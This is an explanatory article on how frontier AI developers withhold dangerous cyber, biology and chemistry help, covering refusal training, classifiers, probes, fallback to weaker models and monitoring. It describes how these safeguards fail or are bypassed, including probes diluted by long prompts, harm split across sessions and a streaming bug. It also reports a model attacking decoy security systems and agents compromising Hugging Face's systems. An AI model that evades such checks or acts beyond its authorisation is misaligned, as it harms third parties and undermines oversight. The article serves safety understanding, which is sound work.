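# Safeguards that withhold dangerous answers from frontier AI models, and the limits of refusal as a control

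## What are these safeguards, and why do they cover cyber, biology and chemistry?

Developers of the most capable AI models build protections that stop those models from giving certain kinds of help. The strictest protections cover computer hacking, biology and chemistry, where a good answer could contribute to mass harm. A model may decline a question, a second AI system may block the answer before the user sees it, or the developer may pass the question to a weaker model. People doing ordinary work run into these protections too, because security engineers and virologists need much of the same information that attackers want.

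Suppose an engineer maintains a software library for reading image files, and someone reports a flaw in it. The engineer asks an AI model for a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take over a machine, to prove that the flaw matters and later to test the repair. An attacker who has found the same library on a hospital's server could send an identical request and use the same program. Adding "I maintain this software" wouldn't distinguish the engineer from the attacker, since anyone can type it. The two cases differ in who is asking and what that person will do with the program, and the text of the request doesn't establish either.

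Help that serves both legitimate and harmful purposes is usually called dual use. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) treats all cybersecurity work with language models as dual use, because defenders who want to patch a weakness before it is attacked need the same skill to find it as attackers do.

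### Four layers

A developer can draw on more information than a single message holds. The four layers of protection differ mostly in which information they use.

Trained refusal is a model's learned tendency to decline some requests based on the conversation. The developer trains the model on examples of good responses, including refusals, and then trains it further using human preferences between answers as a reward signal. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. Further training can therefore undo the tendency to refuse, and a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards) can bypass it.

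A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that judges requests or answers and can block them. In Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers when a classifier blocks the newer one. This is called fallback. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the classifiers for a later model, Claude Opus 5, check files, memory, search results and connected tools as well as what the user types, and any of these can trigger a fallback. The engineer in the example could ask Opus 5 to scan the library for flaws, but the older model would answer a request for the exploit.

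Account-level access uses what the developer knows about the user to tighten or loosen the other layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also run verified-access programmes, which lift some blocks for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. This layer is the most likely to distinguish the engineer from the attacker, but only if the engineer applies and the company checks well.

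The last layer is monitoring after the fact, which looks across many conversations for patterns that no single message shows. To do this, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar or higher capability for 30 days. It also uses these records to find harmless requests that its classifiers blocked by mistake. Monitoring cannot take back an answer that a user already has, but it can lead to a closed account or a better classifier. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy notes that it is difficult to define abuse without invading users' privacy or flagging innocent research.

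Trained refusals and classifiers are both model-layer safeguards, meaning they apply to what a model reads or writes rather than to the systems it acts on. (Industry documents often call training "model-level" and classifiers "system-level" instead.) Developers combine these safeguards because each one is imperfect, and according to the Forum's taxonomy, combining them works best when they fail for unrelated reasons. For example, two safeguards that each miss one dangerous request in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but still one in ten if both miss the same requests.

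GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey of current practice, includes measures that developers take before release, such as filtering dangerous material out of training data and testing a model to decide which safeguards it needs. Dual use also complicates filtering, because the knowledge of pathogens that could help someone modify a virus also supports vaccine research. A model may also infer the missing material from the data that remains.

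### Uplift, and the choice of domains

Plenty of alarming information is already in libraries and on the web, so developers ask how much a model adds. They call this uplift, meaning the help a model gives towards a harmful task beyond what other available tools give. A model that recites a textbook page on toxins gives little uplift, even if the transcript looks bad, while one that finds the mistake in a failed experiment may give a great deal.

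Researchers can measure uplift with a controlled trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one at Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with no safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Groups this small can reveal only large differences, and a written plan leaves out the laboratory work, where a novice might well fail. The institute listed no such trial at the six other companies it reviewed, which included OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

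Cyber, biology and chemistry get special treatment mainly because misuse in these areas could cause severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) concerns harms to national security and public safety, and gives top priority to two kinds of misuse: help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and advanced cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Its remaining priority is advanced autonomous behaviour by the model itself. A topic filter would not catch this, because it is something the model does rather than a subject a user asks about.

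The other reason is that models have become good at these things. In cybersecurity, company thresholds mostly describe either a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or one that runs a whole attack without human help. OpenAI concluded that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the higher of its two cyber levels. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Anthropic expects many people to work hard at getting past its safeguards because cyberattacks can make money.

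The evidence in biology is less direct. Anthropic tested its models on a task from gene therapy, predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated virus, a simple virus that therapies use as a delivery vehicle. Its strongest models did better than specialised protein models, without specific training for the task. Predicting shell assembly is far from designing a dangerous virus, and Anthropic calls it the simplest viral trait to predict in that setting. But the company concluded that blocking a short list of weapons questions might no longer be enough, and for now Fable 5 hands over most requests in biology and chemistry. Anthropic was partly worried about well-resourced groups, whereas the cyber thresholds that the Forum compared in early 2026 focus on low-skilled attackers and mostly leave out experts.

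The list of topics varies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a third category of misuse, harmful manipulation. Fable 5's classifiers also screen for distillation, the large-scale collection of a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic argues that distillation could lead to proliferation, because someone could release the resulting model without safeguards.

### From answers to actions

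So far the danger has been an answer that a person reads and uses. An agent is a model that works towards a goal by using tools over many steps, and it can act without waiting for anyone to read anything. It runs in a loop:

1. The model reads its input: the user's instructions, the conversation so far, and any files or earlier results.
2. It writes either text for the user or a tool call, a structured instruction such as a command to run a program.
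3. The harness, which is the software around the model, carries out the call.
4. The result returns to the model as new input, and the loop starts again.

If the engineer hands the whole job to an agent, the model reads the bug report and the source code, then writes a call to run a test on a damaged image file. The harness runs the test on the engineer's machine. The program crashes, and the error log goes back to the model, which writes its next call. The model produces only text, so a model-layer safeguard works when the model reads its input and writes a call. When the harness runs a command, what the command can reach depends on the permissions that the harness and the machine allow.

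We therefore need to distinguish three things. The *output* is the text the model writes for the user, such as "I can't help with that." An *attempt* is an action the model starts through a tool call, whether or not it works. An *effect* is a change in the world, such as a deleted file or a breached server. Any of these can occur without the others. An agent can write a refusal after its earlier tool calls have run. A call can fail because a password is wrong. A chat answer that involves no tool call has an effect once somebody follows it.

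OpenAI's testing of Astra shows that a model can attempt an attack without causing harm. The company built a simulated version of a hacking evaluation and placed decoy targets around it to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, with no production safeguards in place. Astra never did. Sol's attempts harmed nobody because the targets were fake, but the test copied a real incident in which agents working on the same kind of evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accordingly reports agent tests that grade a model's actions as well as its final response.

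The Hugging Face case also differs from the example of the engineer and the attacker, because the harm did not depend on a malicious user. OpenAI now plans for two routes to serious cyber harm: misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model. When the model acts without authorisation, the user's request may be innocent, in which case there is no reason to refuse it. For Astra, OpenAI added further classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions as it works and can stop a task partway.

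### From refusals to fallback

Trained refusal is the oldest of these layers. By July 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum mentioned it in its safety framework, while only some mentioned dedicated classifiers. Classifiers that block weapons questions also arrived in 2025. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 could not rule out meaningful help towards such weapons, according to its *System card* (2025), so the company released the model under a stricter set of protections that it calls ASL-3. Its classifiers then covered only what it later described as "a narrow selection of bioweapons-related queries". Google also took precautions that year because Gemini 2.5 Deep Think may have reached an early-warning level for CBRN uplift, The Decoder reported. Neither company had shown that its model would enable a weapon, but both acted because they could not rule it out.

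In 2026 the main worry shifted to hacking, and developers restricted some releases. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, because it did not yet have safeguards it trusted for a general release. Fable 5 followed in June with broad classifiers and a fallback to Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* defends the breadth on the grounds that a more precise biology classifier would have taken longer to build and delayed the release. In August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development and release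 while it strengthened the protections, and released Astra in September.

All three companies now have models with such safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5 falls back for requests about cyber, biology and chemistry, while Opus 5 does so only for cyber because the company considers it less dangerous in the life sciences. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some of the blocks lifted for a small group of approved users. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra combines trained refusals, classifiers and later detection, and the company reserves its most advanced cyber abilities for approved testers and defenders. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the same kinds of safeguards under different names: model training, safeguards that run while the model is answering, monitoring with enforcement against accounts, and trusted access. Google at first withheld Argon from the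 public, and *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) described the early version for approved defenders as free of guardrails. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, also went to cyber defenders first.

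## How does a classifier stop a dangerous answer?

A classifier reads a conversation and produces a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the conversation is to contain something forbidden. If the score exceeds a threshold the developer set in advance, the software around the model withholds the answer. Otherwise, the user notices nothing. The hard parts are producing scores that separate a weapons question from a homework question, and using little enough compute to check every conversation.

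### From written rules to a score

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Anthropic builds a classifier, starting from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. The version for chemical weapons permits topics such as common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry, and forbids topics such as acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The permitted topics matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden ones could learn to block chemistry in general.

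OpenAI's monitor for biology starts from a similar document, a taxonomy described in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The taxonomy separates help with weapons, which has hardly any legitimate use, from high-risk dual-use help, such as modifying or propagating a self-replicating biological agent. General scientific explanations that wouldn't let anyone run an experiment count as low risk.

Anthropic next turns the rules into training examples. Real ones would be scarce, since few users ask how to make a nerve agent, so Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse. This model writes questions across all the categories in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any accidental refusals. The researchers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak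 styles, and they use a model to generate more attacks. They also add ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors rather than users.

To cover a new danger, the developer can revise the rules and generate new examples. Sharma and colleagues found that detection generally improved with more training data, more kinds of rewriting and a larger classifier. For Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic weighted the data towards long agent tasks, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

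The classifier starts as an ordinary language model. The developer fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on the labelled examples until it produces a score. Checking a request is fairly simple because the classifier can read all of it, but an answer is harder to check because the classifier has to score it before the model has finished writing it.

Each training example has one label, *y*, which is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the classifier estimates *p*ₜ, the probability that the complete answer will turn out harmful, given the text so far. Training penalises the gap between *p*ₜ and *y* at every token. In use, however, the software can't take back a decision to cut an answer off, so what matters is the highest score so far rather than the latest one. Sharma and colleagues therefore train on a blend of the two:

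scoreₜ = (1 − ω) · *p*ₜ + ω · max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Using the maximum alone would correct only the highest-scoring token in each answer, which can make training unstable.

Lowering the threshold at which the classifier blocks an answer stops more dangerous answers but also more harmless ones. Developers choose the threshold by testing on sample conversations.

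### One exchange, from request to answer

In Anthropic's 2025 design, an input classifier scores the request before the model answers, and an output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. Suppose a user asks a chemistry question that reads like coursework, and the threshold is 0.5 (all numbers here are invented). The input classifier scores the request 0.2, so the model begins to answer. The answer starts with the general reaction but moves on to purifying a restricted chemical. Its score is 0.05 after the opening sentence, 0.3 when it names the chemical, and 0.7 when it reaches the purification. The software then stops the answer, but the user keeps whatever has already appeared on the screen.

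Waiting for the complete answer would give the classifier more text to judge, but people using a chat or coding assistant expect to see text as the model writes it. Stopping partway also depends on the software cutting off the answer promptly once the classifier flags it. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, one attack seemed to succeed on every question because a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

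For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI's system pauses the stream if the model's internal state suggests that harmful text may be coming. A separate check then decides whether to block the answer or let it continue. If the check finds a false alarm, the user gets the rest of the answer after a short wait.

The output classifier in Anthropic's 2025 design also read the answer without the question, so it could miss answers that look harmless alone but are dangerous as a reply to a particular request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) fixed this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an "exchange classifier", which scores the request and then keeps scoring the answer together with the request. This roughly halved the rate at which paid testers found serious weaknesses, but it cost 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model had to read every answer.

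A dangerous request can also appear in an uploaded file, a web page from a search or a note in the model's memory, and the classifiers for Claude Opus 5 check these. OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that could browse the web and run code, scanned the user's messages, external tool calls and the final output.

An exchange with an agent can run to dozens of turns. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so an agent may have taken many steps before being flagged.

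### Why designs moved to two stages

The developer pays for these checks on every conversation, and nearly all conversations are harmless. Monitoring everything with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). A much smaller classifier would be affordable, but one sensitive enough to catch nearly everything dangerous would also block many ordinary requests.

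In a two-stage design, a check that needs little computing screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier instead of refusing. A false alarm then only uses some extra computing, so the developer can make the first check very sensitive. Dangerous conversations that the first check misses are still a serious problem, because the stronger classifier never receives them.

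In the first two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the cheap classifier checked every exchange and passed roughly 10% of them to the strong classifier, which cost about three times as much to run. If a cheap check costs 1 unit and a strong check costs 3, then 100 exchanges cost 100 units for the cheap checks and 30 for the strong ones, so the cheap classifier accounts for about 77% of the total. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier alone, but much of that saving came from using a newer, better-optimised strong classifier, which would have cut the cost threefold by itself. To save much more, the team needed an even cheaper way to check all the traffic.

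### Probes

When a language model processes a token, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. These carry information about the text, and the model computes them whether or not anyone is checking for misuse. A probe is a small formula that turns activations into a score. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

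*p*ₜ = σ(*w* · *a*ₜ + *b*)

Here *a*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

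Unfinished answers also cause a problem when training a probe. Two conversations can share a harmless opening before one of them becomes dangerous. Because each label applies to a whole conversation, plain training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't get an answer flagged. They also weight the error at each token in proportion to exp(*z*ₜ), where *z*ₜ is the averaged raw score. Tokens with low scores then count for very little, while high scores in a harmless conversation are penalised heavily. Each change helped on its own, and the two together worked best.

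On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. The probe's scores agreed less closely with that classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which makes the probe and the classifier worth combining. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

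The finished Constitutional Classifiers++ system uses both a probe and a separate classifier. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the classifier. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Fable 5's cyber safeguards also pair a classifier with a probe trained for that model.

Probes can fail on very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, checking only the prompts and not the model's answers. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that contained whole code repositories and could run to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its score over the entire prompt missed 99% of the attacks, because a few incriminating words hardly change an average over so much text. A probe that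 relied on the most suspicious individual tokens missed none, but wrongly flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

The design they selected takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest one. It missed 3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked well, but cost 22 times as much.

Kramár and colleagues' two-stage system passes prompts with a very low probe score, treats those with a very high score as attacks, and sends only the cases in between to a language model. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, never blocks anything without the separate classifier. Kramár and colleagues found that adding the probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes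 against cyber misuse in Gemini.

OpenAI's original system, used for ChatGPT agent, starts with a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation is about biology, not whether it is dangerous. If the conversation is about biology, a reasoning model determines where the answer falls in the taxonomy and whether the user may see it. A biology student could therefore trigger the second check repeatedly without being refused. For Astra, OpenAI has added activation-based classifiers to the first stage, and the system now also covers cybersecurity and chemistry.

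### What the four designs cost

| Design | What it checks | Stages | Computing cost | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, for Anthropic, 2025 | Requests and answers, separately | One classifier for each | 23.7% on top of the model's own | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Cunningham and colleagues, for Anthropic, 2026 | Answers together with requests | Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% of what the previous classifiers cost | 0.05% of live traffic |
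| Kramár and colleagues, for Google DeepMind, 2026 | Cyber requests only | Probe, then a language model for unclear cases | About 1/50 of using Gemini 2.5 Flash for every check | 0.7% of harmless coding prompts in tests, for the probe alone |
| OpenAI, for ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Messages, tool calls and answers about biology | Topic classifier, then a reasoning model | No figure given with the test results | No overall rate given; about 35% of flags on hard test cases were wrong |

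These figures have different baselines, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The 2025 and 2026 figures, 0.38% and 0.05%, are especially easy to misread because they look the most comparable.

Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38-point difference on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 conversations. The classifiers in that test covered only chemical weapons. With rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. People spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break a different system, an earlier prototype that refused around 44% of traffic. The paper's strong evidence from human attackers therefore applies to a prototype too strict to release, while its evidence for a system users could tolerate comes from automated attacks.

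Cunningham and colleagues' new system refused 0.05% of live traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% they measured for an older-style system. They also compare the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which makes the improvement look more than sevenfold. Their two intermediate designs refused just under 0.04% but needed more compute to run. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the classifiers scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. It includes both correct and mistaken blocks, under fairly narrow rules about weapons. Fable 5's rules cover far more ordinary work, so its refusal rate is likely to be higher.

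The saving in computing is more convincing. If the older classifiers added about a quarter to the model's computing, as in Sharma and colleagues' test, a classifier that needs 3.5% as much as they did would add slightly under 1%. This is a rough estimate, because the two papers used different models, but at that level the extra computing is no longer much of a reason to leave traffic unchecked.

For Gemini, the best probes performed almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and better than the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On an error measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, Flash scored 2.0%, Pro 2.2%, the selected probe 2.6% and Flash Lite 3.7%. The probe also wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that superficially resembled attacks, a much higher rate than for ordinary coding, so false alarms would affect security workers more.

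OpenAI has published more about what its monitor catches. For ChatGPT agent, the topic classifier found 96% of biology-related content, and the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous cases in a set that OpenAI chose for its difficulty. A year later, OpenAI reported that the complete system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, again in tests that used difficult cases.

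The GPT-5.6 results also report request and answer checks separately. In biology, checking requests caught 87.7% and checking answers caught 89.7%. The combined figure is higher than both, presumably because it counts a case as caught if either check flags it. In cybersecurity, the separate figures were 74.9% and 79.8%, and combining the checks added less than one point to the higher figure. If the combined figure does count cases that way, the two checks largely miss the same cyber cases.

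### How classifiers differ from trained refusal

Trained refusal is part of the model, so a developer must retrain the model to change it. OpenAI can switch Astra to a stricter boundary for some accounts, but only because it trained that boundary in beforehand. A classifier is a separate system that the developer can replace without changing the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers reported a way past the model's cyber safeguards in June 2026, and within three weeks Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

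Classifiers can also catch many jailbreak attempts that trained refusal misses. In Sharma and colleagues' automated tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training alone blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts, and adding classifiers raised that to over 95%. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two layers don't miss the same attempts.

Probes are harder to replace independently of the model. Activation patterns differ between models, so a new model needs a new probe even if the rules haven't changed. OpenAI retrains and retunes its activation classifiers for each model.

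The main weakness of classifiers is that they check only the traffic that passes through them. Someone who obtained a model's parameters could run it without the classifier, whereas trained refusal would remain in the model, though it can be undone. A person can also spread a harmful project over several sessions or accounts so that each conversation looks acceptable. OpenAI includes this tactic in its threat model for Astra, and for GPT-5.6 it describes separate automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

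Even within one conversation, a classifier scores text and activations rather than the events themselves. If an agent's command deletes a file but the tool reports that nothing happened, the classifier can use only the command and the false report.

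## What happens when a request is passed to a weaker model?

If the engineer who maintains the image library asks Claude Fable 5 for a working exploit, a cyber classifier will probably block the request and the older Claude Opus 4.8 will answer instead, though perhaps without providing a working exploit. Anthropic uses this fallback more widely than OpenAI or Google and has documented it in more detail.

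### One blocked request

When the classifier blocks Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's apps, the app automatically runs the same request on Opus 4.8 in the same conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the engineer sees a notice about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The app then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. If the engineer next asks for help with release notes, Opus answers that too, although Fable 5 could have done so. The engineer can switch back at any time, but the exploit request is still part of the conversation and may trigger another block.

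Users who don't want a weaker answer can turn off automatic switching. A block then pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

Software developers who use the model through an API, an interface that lets their programs send it requests, can see more of what happened. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns an ordinary successful response, with "refusal" given as the reason it stopped. The response usually also names a category: cyber, biology, frontier AI development, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, or a general category for other harms.

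If the developer has turned fallback on, the API tries the weaker model within the same call and returns a single response. In Anthropic's example, the answer comes after a marker showing that the request passed from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 because of a cyber block. A separate usage record lists both attempts, with no output from Fable 5 and 264 tokens from Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 was the only fallback model when Fable 5 launched, but by early August Anthropic was sending biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Opus 5 now answers blocked requests about biology, chemistry and frontier AI development, while cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8. Axios reported that distillation requests also fell back to Opus 4.8 at launch, but Anthropic now blocks attempts to extract Fable 5's reasoning without passing them to another model.

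Fable 5.1 and 5.2 use the same routing as Fable 5, so they pass requests to the same model, but how often they do so may differ. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, advises developers to expect substantially more refusals than with previous Claude models and to treat a refusal as a normal outcome.

### Which model wrote the answer?

A company that uses Fable 5 may later need to know which model wrote a piece of code, or how often the classifiers intervened. Counting the switch markers seems like the obvious way to find out, but some answers from the weaker model have no marker. With fallback turned on, the API leaves these traces:

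| What happened | What the response contains | What the usage record lists |
|---|---|---|
| Block before any output | Marker, then Opus's answer | Fable 5 with no output, then Opus |
| Block partway through a streamed answer | Fable 5's partial answer, marker, then Opus's continuation | Both models, each with output |
| Block partway through an answer that isn't streamed | Marker, then a fresh answer from Opus | Both models, each with output |
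| Later turn that goes straight to Opus | Opus's answer, with no marker | Opus only, listed as a fallback |
| Opus blocks the request too | Opus's refusal | Both models |

When an answer is streamed, the user sees the text as the model writes it. If a block comes partway through, the user has already seen the beginning, so the API keeps it and Opus continues from there. A program that reads the model's name at the start of the stream will credit the whole answer to Fable 5, including the part Opus wrote, because the API sent that name before the block.

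Without streaming, the API drops the partial answer, and Opus starts again without seeing it. The result looks as if Fable 5 was blocked before it produced any output. Only the usage record shows that it had begun to answer.

An agent's partial answer can also contain tool calls. The API passes only the text to Opus, and Anthropic tells developers to remove some of the earlier tool calls before sending the conversation back for the next turn. If a tool on Anthropic's servers has already run, its result stays in the conversation. A developer who saves only the cleaned-up version could therefore lose the record of part of what Fable 5 tried to do. The switch to Opus also doesn't show whether an earlier call had already run.

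For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends later turns of the conversation directly to the model that answered. This avoids an attempt that the classifier would probably block again. Fable 5 doesn't run on those turns, so there is no switch to mark. If a blocked request is followed by nine ordinary ones within the hour, Opus may write all ten answers with only one marker among them. A count of markers would then miss nine of Opus's answers, and a count of Opus's answers would overstate the number of blocked requests.

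Anthropic's launch guide for developers, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), therefore recommends the usage record as the reliable way to tell which model answered.

In a team of agents, only the agent whose request was blocked moves to the weaker model. Suppose the engineer's main agent asks one subagent to write the exploit and another to update the documentation. The first may continue on Opus while the second stays on Fable 5, so a log with one model name per session would be wrong for part of the team. Each subagent also needs its own fallback setting, because the setting doesn't carry over to model calls that a tool makes.

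Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's apps but off in the API, where developers have to request it on every call. Bricken and colleagues warn that the code for features such as retry buttons often builds its own requests and omits the fallback setting. If the setting is missing, or the weaker model is overloaded, the refusal stands. The developer may not notice, since error-monitoring software will count a refusal as a success. Automatic fallback isn't available for batch jobs, which process many requests together, and a refused item in a batch is labelled "succeeded". Anthropic suggests logging every refusal and every fallback answer, then setting an alert for any gap between the two counts.

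Bills aren't a reliable record of blocks either. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic didn't charge for the input if a classifier blocked a request before any output. It now charges for that input when the block is for biology, frontier AI development or reasoning extraction, to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. It still doesn't charge when the block is for cyber, so the engineer's blocked request would appear in the usage record but add nothing to the bill.

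Fallback can also affect test results. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets a tester name up to three fallback models for Fable 5. With fallback on, a test measures Fable 5 and Opus together, which is closer to what an app user gets. If fallback is off, a blocked task ends in a refusal, and a low score may reflect the classifier more than Fable 5's abilities.

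### Is the weaker model safe enough?

When its classifiers block a request, Anthropic can pass it to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to catch many harmless requests, and a slightly worse answer is more useful to those users than no answer. For the occasional malicious user, the weaker model is supposed to provide less uplift.

Anthropic makes this judgement separately for each subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to new and risky discoveries in biology. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8, which is probably why Fable 5's cyber requests also go straight to Opus 4.8. The later Opus 5.5 is stronger in biology, so it has classifiers similar to Fable 5's and falls back to Opus 5.

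Anyone can already choose Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 directly, so passing a blocked request to one of them gives an attacker very little extra. Fallback is therefore about as safe as offering the weaker model at all, and this argument doesn't require measuring the difference between the models. A possible exception is a streamed answer that the classifier blocks partway, because Opus continues from text it might not have been able to write itself. But the user already has that text and could paste it into a new conversation with Opus.

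At launch, Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.8 was safe to offer as the weaker model because it couldn't complete the high-risk requests, but that doesn't hold for everything Fable 5's classifiers block. After Amazon researchers reported a bypass in June, Anthropic checked whether other models could produce one of the results, a demonstration of how to exploit a single vulnerability. Every model it tested could, including Opus 4.8 and the much smaller Haiku 4.5. Even if the classifier had caught the request and passed it to Opus 4.8, the user might have got the same result.

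Anthropic doesn't consider this work dangerous and describes it as routine defensive security, which the classifiers block only as a precaution. If that's right, the fallback did no harm because there was little to withhold. The case doesn't show how well Opus 4.8 would handle the requests that worry Anthropic most, such as a full attack on a well-defended system. A better test would be to run a sample of blocked requests through Opus 4.8 and ask experts how much the answers would help an attacker. Anthropic's two help pages on switching describe the difference in ability but report no such test.

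The weaker model can also change. A malicious user whose biology request triggers a fallback now gets an answer from Opus 5. In June the answer would have come from Opus 4.8, which is worse at biology. Anthropic would need to repeat its assessment for each such change, and a newer Opus model won't always be weak enough to serve as the fallback. Opus 5.5, for example, is not.

The weaker Opus models have their own safeguards, so Anthropic doesn't rely only on their being less capable. Biology requests have roughly three outcomes. Fable 5 can explain a patient's lab results, Opus 5 can take over a dual-use question about virology, and both models' safeguards should block a request for help with a weapon.

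If Opus also blocks a request, the user gets no answer. They can reword the request, and people who do legitimate defensive security work can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some of the blocks on Opus models. In the API, developers can specify several fallback models to try in order, but Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as permitted fallbacks for Fable 5 and 5.1. If every model declines, the API returns the last refusal.

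### How OpenAI and Google handle flagged requests

OpenAI was rerouting requests four months before Fable 5 came out. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published in February, describes a model for coding agents, the first that OpenAI treated as High, the lower of its two cyber levels. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out. A two-stage monitor, similar to the biology monitor for ChatGPT agent, checked prompts, tool calls and answers. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, high-risk traffic then went to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking.

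The monitor's test results help explain why OpenAI might prefer rerouting to refusal. On deliberately difficult cases, it caught 88.8% of the answers it was meant to catch, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged belonged in that group. Sending three harmless answers to a weaker model for every risky one is annoying, but less so than refusing all four. (The ratio in ordinary use could be quite different, since OpenAI chose the test cases for their difficulty.)

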